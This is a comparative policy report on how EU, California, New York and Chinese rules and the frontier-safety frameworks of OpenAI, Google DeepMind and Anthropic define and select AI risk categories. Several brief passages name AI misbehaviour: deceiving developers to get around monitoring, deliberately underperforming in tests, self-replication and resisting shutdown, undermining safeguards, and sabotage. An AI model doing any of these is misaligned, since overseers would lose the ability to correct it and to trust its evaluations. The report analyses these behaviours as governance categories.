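In the European Union and California, a legal definition can decide whether an AI developer has to test for a risk, publish a plan for it or report it to an official. Companies can ignore the categories in the International AI Safety Report without breaking any rule, because the report makes no policy recommendations. The EU's definition is broad and leaves much of the sorting of risks to developers, while California's is narrow, with numerical thresholds and a closed list of causes.

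### Uses and models in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains two separate classifications. One sorts AI systems into tiers by what people use them for. The Act prohibits a few uses, such as some kinds of scoring people on their social behaviour. It allows high-risk uses, such as choosing job candidates, but attaches strict duties to them. Some other uses carry only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, and most uses carry no special duties. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 on which systems belong in the high-risk tier.

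The other classification covers general-purpose models and depends on what a model can do. The Act calls the most capable ones "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
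- It can spread at scale "across the value chain", from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The developer of either kind of model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

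*Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on legal responsibility for AI disasters, shows how the two classifications differ. A tool that evaluates job candidates is high-risk because of its use, but the model inside it may pose systemic risks even during training, for example if it develops an ability to deceive. The classifications are also independent. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital-rights organisation CDT, points out that a product built on a model with systemic risk can fall outside all the regulated tiers.

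EU law uses "systemic" much more broadly than the International AI Safety Report does. Under the EU definition, biological attacks and loss of control could be systemic risks too.

### How a developer identifies its risks

Few developers could work from the definition alone, so the Act provides for a code of practice. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote its chapter on safety and security, and Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the three working groups. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary. Following it helps a company demonstrate that it complies with the Act but is not conclusive evidence. A developer that signs has to identify systemic risks in four steps:

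1. Compile a list of risks that the model could pose, based on five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives examples to draw on, including privacy, non-discrimination, the environment and concentration of power.
2. Analyse the nature and sources of each risk. The Code treats the conditions in the legal definition as essential. It also lists features that contribute, such as harm that spreads quickly or is hard to reverse.
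3. Decide which of these risks are systemic.
4. Add four "specified" risks, whatever the earlier steps showed.

| Specified risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making attacks or accidents easier to cause or more damaging |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure |
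| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers |

The developer then writes scenarios for each identified risk, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. For the four specified risks, it must also define measurable capability levels, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. One level might be the ability to plan a whole cyberattack without help. For any other risk, the developer may use different criteria if capability levels are unsuitable.

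Most of the process is therefore the same for specified and other risks. The main difference is who decides that a risk needs attention. A developer can conclude that discrimination is irrelevant to its model, for example, but can't rule out cyber offence in the same way. It has to send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, a report describing how it identified its risks, so officials can question the decision.

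The Code also separates risks from their sources, unlike many published lists. The sources it lists are 14 model capabilities, ten model tendencies and 13 other factors, such as weak security or a large number of users. One of the tendencies is "discriminatory bias", so a developer must consider bias as a possible source of harm even though large-scale discrimination is not a specified risk.

### How discrimination left the mandatory list

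The first two of the three drafts included discrimination in their lists of systemic risks. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates the drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version to 10 July 2025. According to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*, the November draft had six types of systemic risk: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The table tracks the main risks from that draft onward.

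| Risk | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Harmful manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Discrimination | Mandatory if large-scale and illegal | Optional | Example to consider |
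| Privacy | To consider | Optional | Example to consider |
| Environment | To consider | Dropped | Example to consider |

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December, moved automated AI research into the category of loss of human oversight. It kept discrimination as a category but excluded deliberate misuse from it. The choice of risks depended partly on practical considerations, such as whether major international frameworks recognised a risk and whether a developer could assess it.

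By March the drafters had made discrimination one of the optional risks. Developers had to consider these risks if they were reasonably foreseeable, but had to select them for full assessment only if they were specific to high-impact capabilities. The *Safety and Security Framework*, an example document that the AI evaluation organisation METR based mainly on the March draft, has headings for the four risks that remained mandatory.

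The drafters accepted that the optional risks were serious but thought them "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including the EU's rules on data protection and online platforms. After the final version appeared, the chairs gave a further reason in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, calling the link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the legal definition. They had written the chapter for about five to 15 companies, and they warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. They also mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints.

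### The objections

CDT argued that the March draft interpreted the law too narrowly. Under the draft, a model had to be advanced enough to count as having systemic risk, and each risk had to result from what made the model advanced. A hiring model's unfair bias against women might not meet the second condition, because older models have the same bias. CDT thought a model's reach should matter too, since a bias in one widely used model can spread to thousands of products.

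The text of the Act partly supports both sides. The phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" favours the drafters. But Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says that systemic risks increase with both capabilities and reach, and it lists "harmful bias and discrimination" among them. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but are not binding in themselves. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) sorted the risks that the Act mentions into a different set of four: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, weapons and other threats to public health and safety, and harmful bias and discrimination. It had no separate category for loss of control.

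CDT also disputed the claim that discrimination has nothing to do with advanced capabilities. It cited research in which larger models processed African American English better but could show more bias against it. This research shows that bias can increase with model size, but not that the effect is large enough to harm society.

CDT's case is stronger on the other laws that were supposed to fill the gap. The seller of a high-risk hiring tool has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by giving users technical information. If the tool is biased because of its underlying model, the seller may be unable to fix the bias, and the model's developer may have no duty to try. The EU's law on online platforms requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights, but only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU.

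Civil society groups added, in a joint letter published by CDT (2025), that the draft departed from international consensus. CDT also noted that the 2025 International AI Safety Report treated privacy and the environment as systemic risks. This argument has since weakened, because the report's 2026 edition dropped both headings and the one for bias.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, objected to the choice of risk categories in the first draft. In its comments, *EU AI Act*, it warned that focusing on those categories would leave too few resources for risks with better recent evidence. It still objected to the selected risks in the March draft, and wanted companies to concentrate on more immediate concerns.

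The final Code made a partial concession by restoring the environment and requiring developers to draw on the examples when they compile their lists of risks. But it kept the test that a risk must be specific to advanced capabilities, so a developer could consider discrimination and then set it aside for the same reason as before.

According to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic committed to signing the code in July 2025, and Meta refused. A signature doesn't show what a company thinks of the risk list in particular, and several developers already tested for similar dangers under their own policies. Meta still has to assess systemic risks under the Act, but it has not committed to the four specified ones. The AI Office had already suggested, in a note to the December draft, that the list might belong in official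 guidelines, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for companies that don't sign.

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the AI Office can enforce them from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones.

### Thirteen categories under the same definition

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, by Risto Uuk and colleagues, shows how much longer a list based on the EU's definition can be. They wrote it in 2024 to help with the taxonomy that the Act called for. From 1,781 documents they selected 86 on large-scale risks from AI, and found 13 categories:

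- control, security and warfare
- democracy and information
- discrimination and fundamental rights
- economy, environment and power
- governance, irreversible change and harms to non-humans

The Code's four specified risks correspond roughly to control, warfare, security, and a mixture of democracy and information. Most of the other categories appear among its examples, including the welfare of animals and other non-humans. The Code treats "irreversible change" as a feature that makes any risk more serious. "Governance", meaning the failure of regulators to keep up with AI, has no clear equivalent among the examples, and a developer could hardly test a model for it.

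Uuk and colleagues quote the EU's definition but apply only part of it. They use "systemic" to mean large-scale and societal, and their search included documents about AI in general. They didn't check whether each risk was specific to the most capable models, the condition that kept discrimination off the Code's mandatory list. They also recorded what academics had written without judging whether it was plausible. Their list is a good source of candidates for the Code's first step, but it doesn't establish which risks the law covers.

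### California's thresholds and causes

Uuk and colleagues found that systemic risks tend to build up gradually and rarely have a single source. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is about sudden events. The state enacted it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimated that the law covered about five to eight companies.

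The text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to harm of a certain size. Either more than 50 people must be killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses must exceed $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

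- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

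A risk must meet the threshold and also involve one of the three causes. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* makes this unclear by listing the threshold and the causes as four separate possibilities. On that reading, any expert-level help with a weapon would count, even if it could hurt only one person.

The threshold was lowered while the bill was before the legislature. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an earlier version that required harm to more than 100 people. An accident that seriously injured 70 people would not have met that threshold but meets the one in the law. Both thresholds are far below the "thousands of deaths" in one definition used by safety researchers.

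In its findings, the legislature refers to catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions". These are two of the three categories in the International AI Safety Report. The legislature doesn't mention the third, systemic risks. The definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover discrimination, pollution or job losses, however many people they affect.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and summarise its assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

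The duty to report incidents covers a broader category, the "critical safety incident". Such incidents include loss of control that injures even one person. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

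### One cyberattack under both laws

Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to attack hospital computers in Europe and California. The model finds the weaknesses and writes the code, while the gang chooses the targets and approves each step. The attack destroys $3 billion worth of data and equipment, but nobody is hurt.

Under the EU's Code, the risk of such an attack counts as cyber offence even though people directed the model, because the category includes making sophisticated attacks much easier for criminals. A developer that had signed the Code would have had to test for this ability before release.

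Under California's law, the damage is three times the threshold and comes from one incident, but none of the three causes clearly applies. The model did not help with the listed weapons. It did what its users wanted, and they supervised it throughout. The risk of this attack is therefore probably not a "catastrophic risk", in which case the developer's framework would not have to cover it. If the gang had given the model one instruction and left it to work alone, the same damage would qualify under both laws.

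The law does not settle whether supervision by criminals is "meaningful". A court might decide that it is not, since the phrase suggests someone who could prevent the harm. Treating the cases differently may make sense, because ordinary criminal law can already punish people who direct an attack. But the developer's safeguards and the hospitals' losses would be much the same in both cases.

The two laws differ more clearly on manipulation. A model that helped swing an election by deceiving millions of voters would fall under one of the Code's specified risks, but it could not meet California's threshold without injuries or property damage.

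The pharmacy chatbot would probably fall outside both definitions. If its wrong doses made 60 children seriously ill over a year, the harm would probably count as many incidents under California law, not one, and none of the three causes would apply. In the EU, the model's developer could argue that weaker models make the same mistakes.

### New York's version

The original text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, used a different category, "critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

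The amended text, also from the New York State Senate, repeals the original article and adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk, with the same thresholds, causes and exclusions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* likewise finds the two definitions identical. The hospital attack would therefore raise the same question about human oversight in New York as in California.

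The laws differ in the oversight, duties and penalties they attach to the category. New York creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee its law. Large developers fund the office and must file a statement identifying their owners and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

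New York also requires faster reports. If a developer learns in February 2027 that it lost control of a model and someone was injured, it will have 72 hours to tell New York and 15 days to tell California.

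## The dangers that AI developers choose to track

Before any law required it, AI companies began listing the dangers they would test for. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed. Google DeepMind became the third in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes these frameworks as a foundation for later laws in California, New York and the EU.

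The lists of tracked categories are short because each category is a dangerous capability that a developer promises to test for and to meet with set safeguards. The current lists are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The table uses the categories from version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026.

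| Developer | Categories | What admits a risk | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Five written criteria | Tests before major releases; safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development at "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment | A judgement that serious harm is most likely to arise there | Tests before a new model's first release; above a threshold, an internal body must find the remaining risk acceptable |
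| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; high-stakes sabotage; automated research | A judgement that the capability could lead to catastrophe | Published risk reports, with provision for outside review |

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI has the most explicit rules for choosing which dangers to track. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A capability becomes a tracked category only if it creates a risk that meets all five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on a framework by Meta. The table applies these criteria to two hypothetical cases. OpenAI has not published its own scoring of either case.

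| Criterion | What it requires | A beginner makes a known biological weapon | Propaganda slowly erodes trust in elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from AI to severe harm | Yes | Probably |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Yes; tests can cover each stage of the work | Doubtful; tests can show whether a model changes minds, but not what then happens to a country |
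| Severe | Harm above OpenAI's threshold | Yes | Only if lost trust leads to mass violence or economic collapse |
| Net new | Impossible at that scale or cost, or for that actor, with the tools of 2021 | Yes; a beginner could not have done it | Disputable; governments already ran such campaigns, but at greater cost |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or that nobody can repair | Yes | Doubtful; the harm is gradual, and journalists, schools or new laws may repair some of it |

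The propaganda case doesn't clearly fail any criterion, but it has to meet all of them, and three or four are in doubt. Mass unemployment, another slow harm, might cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which would make it severe. But it would probably fail the fifth criterion, because it builds up over years and governments can respond with benefits and retraining. Biased hiring software fails earlier criteria, because employers and their software discriminated before 2021 and the damage rarely includes deaths.

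A slow harm can still satisfy the fifth criterion if it is irremediable. The runaway automated economy in Critch and Russell's story "The Production Web" is severe, new and irremediable. But it would fail the measurability criterion, because it depends on how thousands of companies use AI and compete with one another, and no pre-release test of a single model could measure that.

Requiring that a risk be measurable can exclude sudden harms too. Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked nuclear and radiological weapons together with chemical and biological ones. It then stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons, explaining that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Nuclear weapons are as severe and sudden as any danger on the list, so their removal shows that a danger's inclusion depends partly on whether a company can test for it.

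OpenAI applied the criteria more generously to AI self-improvement, the ability of a system to speed up AI research. OpenAI worries that new capabilities could arrive faster than its staff can find and control the dangers they bring. The harm is indirect, like that of propaganda, because faster research doesn't kill anyone by itself, but it has a measurable threshold. One sign of the Critical level is a model that brings about a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

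Capabilities that don't meet the criteria can go on a second list of "research categories", where OpenAI promises to study the danger and develop tests. There are five:

- acting for long periods without human direction
- deliberately underperforming in tests
- surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown
- undermining the safeguards placed on it
- helping with nuclear or radiological weapons

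Most of these concern misalignment. Several also affect the tracked categories, because a model that hides its abilities makes every other test less reliable.

### Whether the criteria still hold

The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework appears to be still in force. In a separate document on its legal duties, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. It was still applying the framework's thresholds that September, when it announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

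Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. A 2025 forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had pointed out that the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. Because of this evidence and a separate incident involving Hugging Face, the company had paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

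In the same August statement, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It cited the danger of training and testing models inside the company, so the planned revision is more about when to look for dangers than which ones to track. At the end of September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its new training practices. It has not announced a change to the five criteria.

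### The removal of persuasion

Persuasion was a tracked category in the first version of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI removed it in April 2025, saying that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that the risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It referred to its definition of severe harm but did not specify which criteria the risks failed. It promised to handle persuasion by other means, including investigating influence operations and banning the use of its products for political campaigning.

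The first reason concerns who can best reduce the danger, not how large the danger is, and it isn't one of the five criteria. A company could accept it and still measure how persuasive its models are becoming. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to its list of research categories, which is meant for capabilities that fall short of the criteria but might contribute to severe harm. It didn't put persuasion on that list, so the framework no longer includes persuasion at all.

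*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an article in *Fortune*, reported the change and objections to it. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology policy, objected that persuasion can be especially dangerous for children and for people in authoritarian states. Her objection is partly to the threshold itself, since a danger to particular groups may never cause thousands of deaths.

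Later research gives Etzioni's argument some support. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, cites growing evidence that language models can be at least as persuasive as people in many domains. Because they cost little to use, a political group could target hundreds of thousands of voters individually. In FAR.AI's August 2025 tests, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models tried to persuade users of controversial claims and conspiracy theories almost every time. These tests record whether a model attempts persuasion, not whether anyone changes their mind, so they fall well short of tracking severe harm.

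Manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's documents because of the law, though OpenAI's view of it has changed little. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal document of May 2026, covers the four risks that the EU's code of practice makes mandatory: cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It takes its much lower numerical threshold from California's law, so OpenAI now has two short lists with very different thresholds for harm. OpenAI has defined tiers of capability for the first three risks and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It has defined no tiers for manipulation, and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

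### Google DeepMind's opposite choice

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. A representative told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that the company had developed new tests for harmful manipulation.

The two companies agree about much of the evidence. Google DeepMind calls the research "nascent" and its own threshold "exploratory". It also acknowledges that manipulation does harm more slowly than other misuse and that society has ways to defend itself. Under OpenAI's fifth criterion, both points would count against tracking the risk at all. Google DeepMind uses them only to decide how much protection a manipulative model needs, and it still recommends the same level of security against theft as it does for models that could help with weapons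 or cyberattacks.

Google DeepMind has no checklist for deciding which risks to track. Its staff consider a wide range of risks, using internal taxonomies and outside research, and select the areas where they think serious harm is most likely. They then identify the main paths to severe harm and set each threshold at the minimum capabilities a model would need. This approach can include dangers that are hard to measure, but its results are harder for outsiders to check. A critic can argue that OpenAI misapplied one of its criteria, but Google DeepMind doesn't explain in detail how it judges likelihood.

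In April 2026 the company added a lower tier, "tracked capability levels", for harm that is significant but not severe. It set one level for weapons and one for models able to evade basic oversight, but none for manipulation. A model that would do significant but not severe harm through manipulation therefore doesn't reach any threshold.

The manipulation category has led to testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about eleven pages assessing the model's capability for manipulation, five for weapons and two for cyberattacks. However, its chapter on safeguards against misuse has headings for weapons and cyberattacks but none for manipulation.

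The companies also define the category differently. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns a model that changes people's beliefs and behaviour "over the course of interactions with the model", and Google DeepMind (2026) describes these as direct interactions between people and AI. OpenAI's legal document covers influence operations and election interference. If a government used a model to write thousands of fake news articles for readers who never spoke to the model, the case would fit OpenAI's definition but probably not Google DeepMind's threshold.

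### Anthropic's change of consequences

Anthropic (2026) describes its policy as a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks. Two of the four categories in version 3.0 concern chemical and biological weapons. One covers help with known weapons, and the other covers help with new ones that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. A third category covers systems that could automate or greatly speed up the work of leading research teams. Version 3.0 had no threshold for cyberattacks, which the other two companies track.

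The sabotage category is unusual because it depends on how people use a system as well as on what the system can do. It covers AI that people rely on heavily, that has wide access to sensitive assets, and that could make a later catastrophe more likely through sabotage. A model that falls outside the category in a laboratory test could enter it after a company gives it control of the company's computers.

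Anthropic has changed how it commits to respond to the dangers on its list more than the other two companies have. The first version of its policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time, as GovAI recounts. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. The policy now separates recommendations for the whole industry from Anthropic's own commitments, which include a safety roadmap and the risk reports. Anthropic therefore responds to a tracked danger mainly by publishing an argument about the risk, while OpenAI sets a condition for releasing the model.

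### From three categories to 314

The same companies also publish usage policies, which are far longer and list what customers may not do with their products. The most thorough study of these policies is *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, by Zeng, Klyman and colleagues. They collected 16 policies from AI companies and eight from governments in the EU, the United States and China, extracted the risks named in each, and combined them into 314 categories arranged in four levels. The top level consists of system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights risks. These four divide into 16 groups, then 45, then the 314.

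The 314 entries are a combined total from all 24 documents, and no single company had that many. Pairing one list with another, such as kinds of privacy violation with types of personal data, also adds to the total. The number therefore reflects both how many dangers the policies cover and how finely they divide them.

The researchers then built a test, *AIR-Bench 2024*, with 5,694 prompts that check how models respond to requests in each category. The underlying policies predate the EU's code and California's law, which give developers a much shorter set of risks to assess. OpenAI has since based a document on that set. Companies and governments now agree more about the few largest dangers, though a catalogue of everything they prohibit would not show this.

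A company can have both kinds of list because a usage policy covers what people do with models, while a tracked list covers what models can do. Suppose a swindler uses a cloned voice to steal $2,000 from a pensioner. The company can prohibit this in one line and close the swindler's account without deciding how well a model must imitate voices before it becomes dangerous. To track voice fraud as OpenAI tracks cyberattacks, the company would need a path from the fraud to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, a test that predicts such harm, and a threshold at which it would delay a product. A rule about medical advice can likewise cover the pharmacy chatbot's wrong dose of fever syrup, but the mistake is not new, and a single case is nowhere near the scale of harm required for tracking.

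### The case for a short list and the case against

One argument for keeping the list short is that each category adds work. Companies must design tests for it, repeat them for new models and maintain working safeguards. After Astra, OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, and it reported delays to its research. A company that had to do as much for 314 categories would probably do most of that work badly.

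A threshold also has to be clear enough to act on. OpenAI could recognise that Astra might be Critical because it had described in advance what a Critical model could do. "Harm to democracy" has no comparable point at which engineers would know to stop, and managers under pressure to release a product could always argue that they had not reached it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presented the shorter list as a "sharper focus" on the risks that matter most.

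These arguments justify having few categories with strict consequences, but they don't show that the companies chose the right ones. If a danger must be measurable before a company tracks it, the company has less reason to fund research on how to measure it. OpenAI's research categories partly address this problem, but they don't include persuasion. Google DeepMind's experience suggests that a company can add an uncertain category first and develop the tests later, although nobody yet knows whether those tests predict large-scale harm.

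Another objection is that each company writes its own criteria, judges whether a risk meets them and can change the list. It also has a commercial interest in the result, because every category is a possible reason to delay a product. OpenAI at least removed persuasion publicly and gave reasons. The legal lists now limit this freedom, since a developer that signs the EU's code can't drop manipulation as OpenAI did in 2025. But those lists don't help with mass unemployment or "The Production Web", which appear on none of the three companies' lists and which no company could prevent by testing its own models.

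## China's AI Safety Governance Framework, sorted by where a risk arises

China's AI Safety Governance Framework includes mass unemployment, a risk the three companies leave out. TC260, the committee that writes China's national cybersecurity standards, produces the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. TC260 published versions in September of 2024, 2025 and 2026, all as guidance, not law. The first version separated risks that arise in the technology from risks that arise when people use it. The second added a class for the effects of widespread use on society, and the third kept all three classes.

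### The 2024 version

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks, 13 "inherent" and 13 in "applications". A table at the end matches each risk with at least one technical measure. The risks fall into seven groups, and the examples below come from each group.

| Class | Group (number of risks) | Example | Matching technical measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models and algorithms (6) | A model presents invented content as fact | Explain how systems reach their outputs; set secure development standards |
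| Inherent | Data (4) | Badly trained workers label training data wrongly | Use accurate, diverse data and filter out errors |
| Inherent | AI systems (3) | An attacker uses up a system's computing power | Run computing platforms so that service continues |
| Application | Cyberspace (5) | Office staff type business secrets into a chatbot | Make systems follow the law when they output sensitive data |
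| Application | Real world (3) | A model helps non-experts make a biological weapon | Limit what the system offers; trace who uses it and for what |
| Application | Cognitive (2) | Personalised services narrow what people see | Prevent abusive profiling of users |
| Application | Ethical (3) | Systems sort people into groups and treat some worse | Filter training data and check outputs |

TC260 groups inherent risks by the part of the system where they arise, but application risks by where the effects appear. The first grouping suits engineers because, unlike DeepMind's list, it keeps together most of the risks that better training data could reduce. Bias is an exception because TC260 traces it partly to poor data but lists it under models and algorithms. It lists discrimination again under ethics.

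The pharmacy chatbot's wrong dose of fever syrup also fits both classes. It is an "unreliable output", which TC260 treats as an inherent risk. It also threatens personal safety in the real world, a category where TC260 mentions errors by systems used in diagnosis and treatment.

### Who should do what

The table of remedies is an advantage, but many of TC260's pairings of risks with measures are loose. For AI used in cyberattacks, the measure is to protect the model from tampering, which does not stop a criminal from using an intact model. For failures in fields such as medicine and transport, the only measure is to trace the use of AI systems to prevent dangerous uses such as making weapons of mass destruction. This does not help prevent errors such as a wrong drug dose. Another measure in the same group, limiting a system to services that suit the user's situation, would have been a better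 match.

The table also assigns policy measures, such as research on explainability, but to groups of risks and not to each one. It doesn't name a responsible party. A separate chapter contains 35 guidelines for four kinds of people and organisations:

- **Developers** should test their models regularly and look for bias.
- **Service providers** should monitor risks and report safety incidents to the authorities.
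- **Users in key sectors**, such as hospitals, should be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident.
- **General users** should read the terms of service and avoid entering sensitive information unnecessarily.

Readers can therefore work out who should deal with many of the risks, but they have to match the two lists themselves. Version 2.0 replaced this arrangement with guidelines for each stage of a system's life, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Organising the guidelines by stage makes it harder to overlook a period such as maintenance, but one stage may involve several organisations.

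Chinese officials say version 3.0 again clarifies responsibilities. According to the Chinese news report *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (CNR, 2026), government departments are to improve rules and standards and monitor risks, while companies are to build safety into every step from design to withdrawal. In the same report, an official at the internet regulator admitted that China still lacks adequate routine testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. TC260 can therefore match a risk with a remedy before anyone has a good way to check whether the remedy works.

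### AI-written disinformation

Suppose a false article claims that a bank is about to fail, and customers rush to withdraw their money. Version 1.0 would classify the article by how it came about. If a chatbot invented the story in response to an innocent question, it is an unreliable output. If an attacker planted the story in the chatbot's training data, it is a data risk. The distinction is useful because the first case calls for a more reliable model and the second for better control of the data. But a bank that finds the article online may be unable to tell which happened.

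If someone asked for the article to spread it, the case belongs in the application class, where two entries fit. "Information and content safety", a cyberspace risk, covers the spread of false information, and "cognitive warfare", a cognitive risk, covers making and spreading fake news. TC260 gives no rule for choosing between them, but it emphasizes sovereignty and social order more in the second entry, so a foreign government's campaign would probably go there.

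The choice of category affects the remedy. The measure for content safety is again to protect the model from tampering, while the measures for cognitive warfare include better detection of AI-generated content. Detection would help in both cases, regardless of who wrote the article or why.

### The third class and the five grades

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) analyses version 2.0 for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In 2024, TC260 mentioned work only briefly, in a passage on how AI might change traditional views of employment, having children and education. In version 2.0, published in 2025, it warned directly that demand for traditional labour would fall sharply and that reliance on AI could weaken people's ability to learn, do research and create.

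SESEC describes the new class, "derivative" risks, as the wider effects of large-scale use on society and the environment, including lost jobs and pressure on energy supplies. This class resembles the systemic category in the International AI Safety Report and has the same weakness, since a shortage of electricity and a loss of creativity have little in common except scale. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* also attributes this third class to the 2024 version, but the official text of that version has only two classes.

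Version 2.0 also introduced five grades of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Three factors determine the grade:

- where people use the system
- how intelligent it is
- how widely they use it

EU law classifies use and capability separately, whereas TC260 combines them. TC260's third factor is close to the "reach" that CDT wanted the EU's code to consider. The pharmacy chatbot might score high on the first factor, since it gives medical advice, and low on the other two. Sheehan and Singer find the grading "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and TC260 expects regulators in each sector to adapt it.

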